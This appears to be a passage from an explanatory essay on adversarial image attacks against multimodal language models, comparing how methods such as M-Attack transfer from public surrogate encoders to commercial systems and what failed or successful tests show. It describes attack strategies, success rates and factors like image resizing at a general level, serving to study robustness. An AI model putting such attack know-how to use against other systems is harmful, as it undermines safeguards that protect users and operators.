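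Attacks that combine text with pictures show a similar pattern. As with the colour and outline learners, a model can resist an attack that works on most others and still be vulnerable to a different one. *PHANTOM* (2026) compares several strategies on 15 models, using a fixed set of attacks. The strategy that worked most widely largely failed on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Those two models were especially vulnerable to another strategy, which worked less well on models with public weights.

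### What a failure or a success can show

If a fixed set of adversarial images fails on a later model with normal accuracy on unaltered images, the set does not succeed against every learner. The procedure that produced the images may still work, though, because an attacker can run it again with newer surrogate models, a larger budget or the target model's outputs.

The procedure is also harder to refute because its description is often vague. A test can contradict the claim that M-Attack works with three specified encoders and a set number of steps, but if the claim is only that some surrogate and some settings work, a failed test may just mean that the attacker hasn't searched long enough.

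Success on every service tested is limited evidence that an attack can succeed against every learning rule, because the services' models may be similar. They may have trained on many of the same captioned images from the web, and their image encoders may resemble the public ones that attackers use as surrogates. In the transfer experiments, adversarial images made with ordinary CLIP rarely fooled systems with adversarially trained encoders, so how one component is trained can matter more than which company built the system.

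Evidence on whether commercial models are harder to attack is mixed, so a target's secrecy and size are poor guides to how well it will resist. *ADVEDM* (2025) reports that success fell by roughly 20% and 30% for two attacks when the researchers moved from targets they partly knew to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also describes direct transfer as less effective on commercial models, which its researchers attacked with several surrogates at once. But Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that M-Attack fooled Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, only 39% of the time and GPT-5 far more often.

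A deployed service may also resize or compress pictures, reject suspicious ones or send them to a different model, and the company can change any of this without announcing it. Shrinking a picture can erase the faint pattern an attack adds before the model receives it, and a later release that accepts larger pictures might be vulnerable again. The difference between M-Attack's 9% on one Claude release and 85% on another could come from the encoder, the handling of pictures or the two teams' methods, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

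Keeping the inputs fixed would at least rule out the last of these explanations. Li and colleagues have published their altered images, so anyone can send the same files and the unaltered originals to each new release and count how often the descriptions are wrong.
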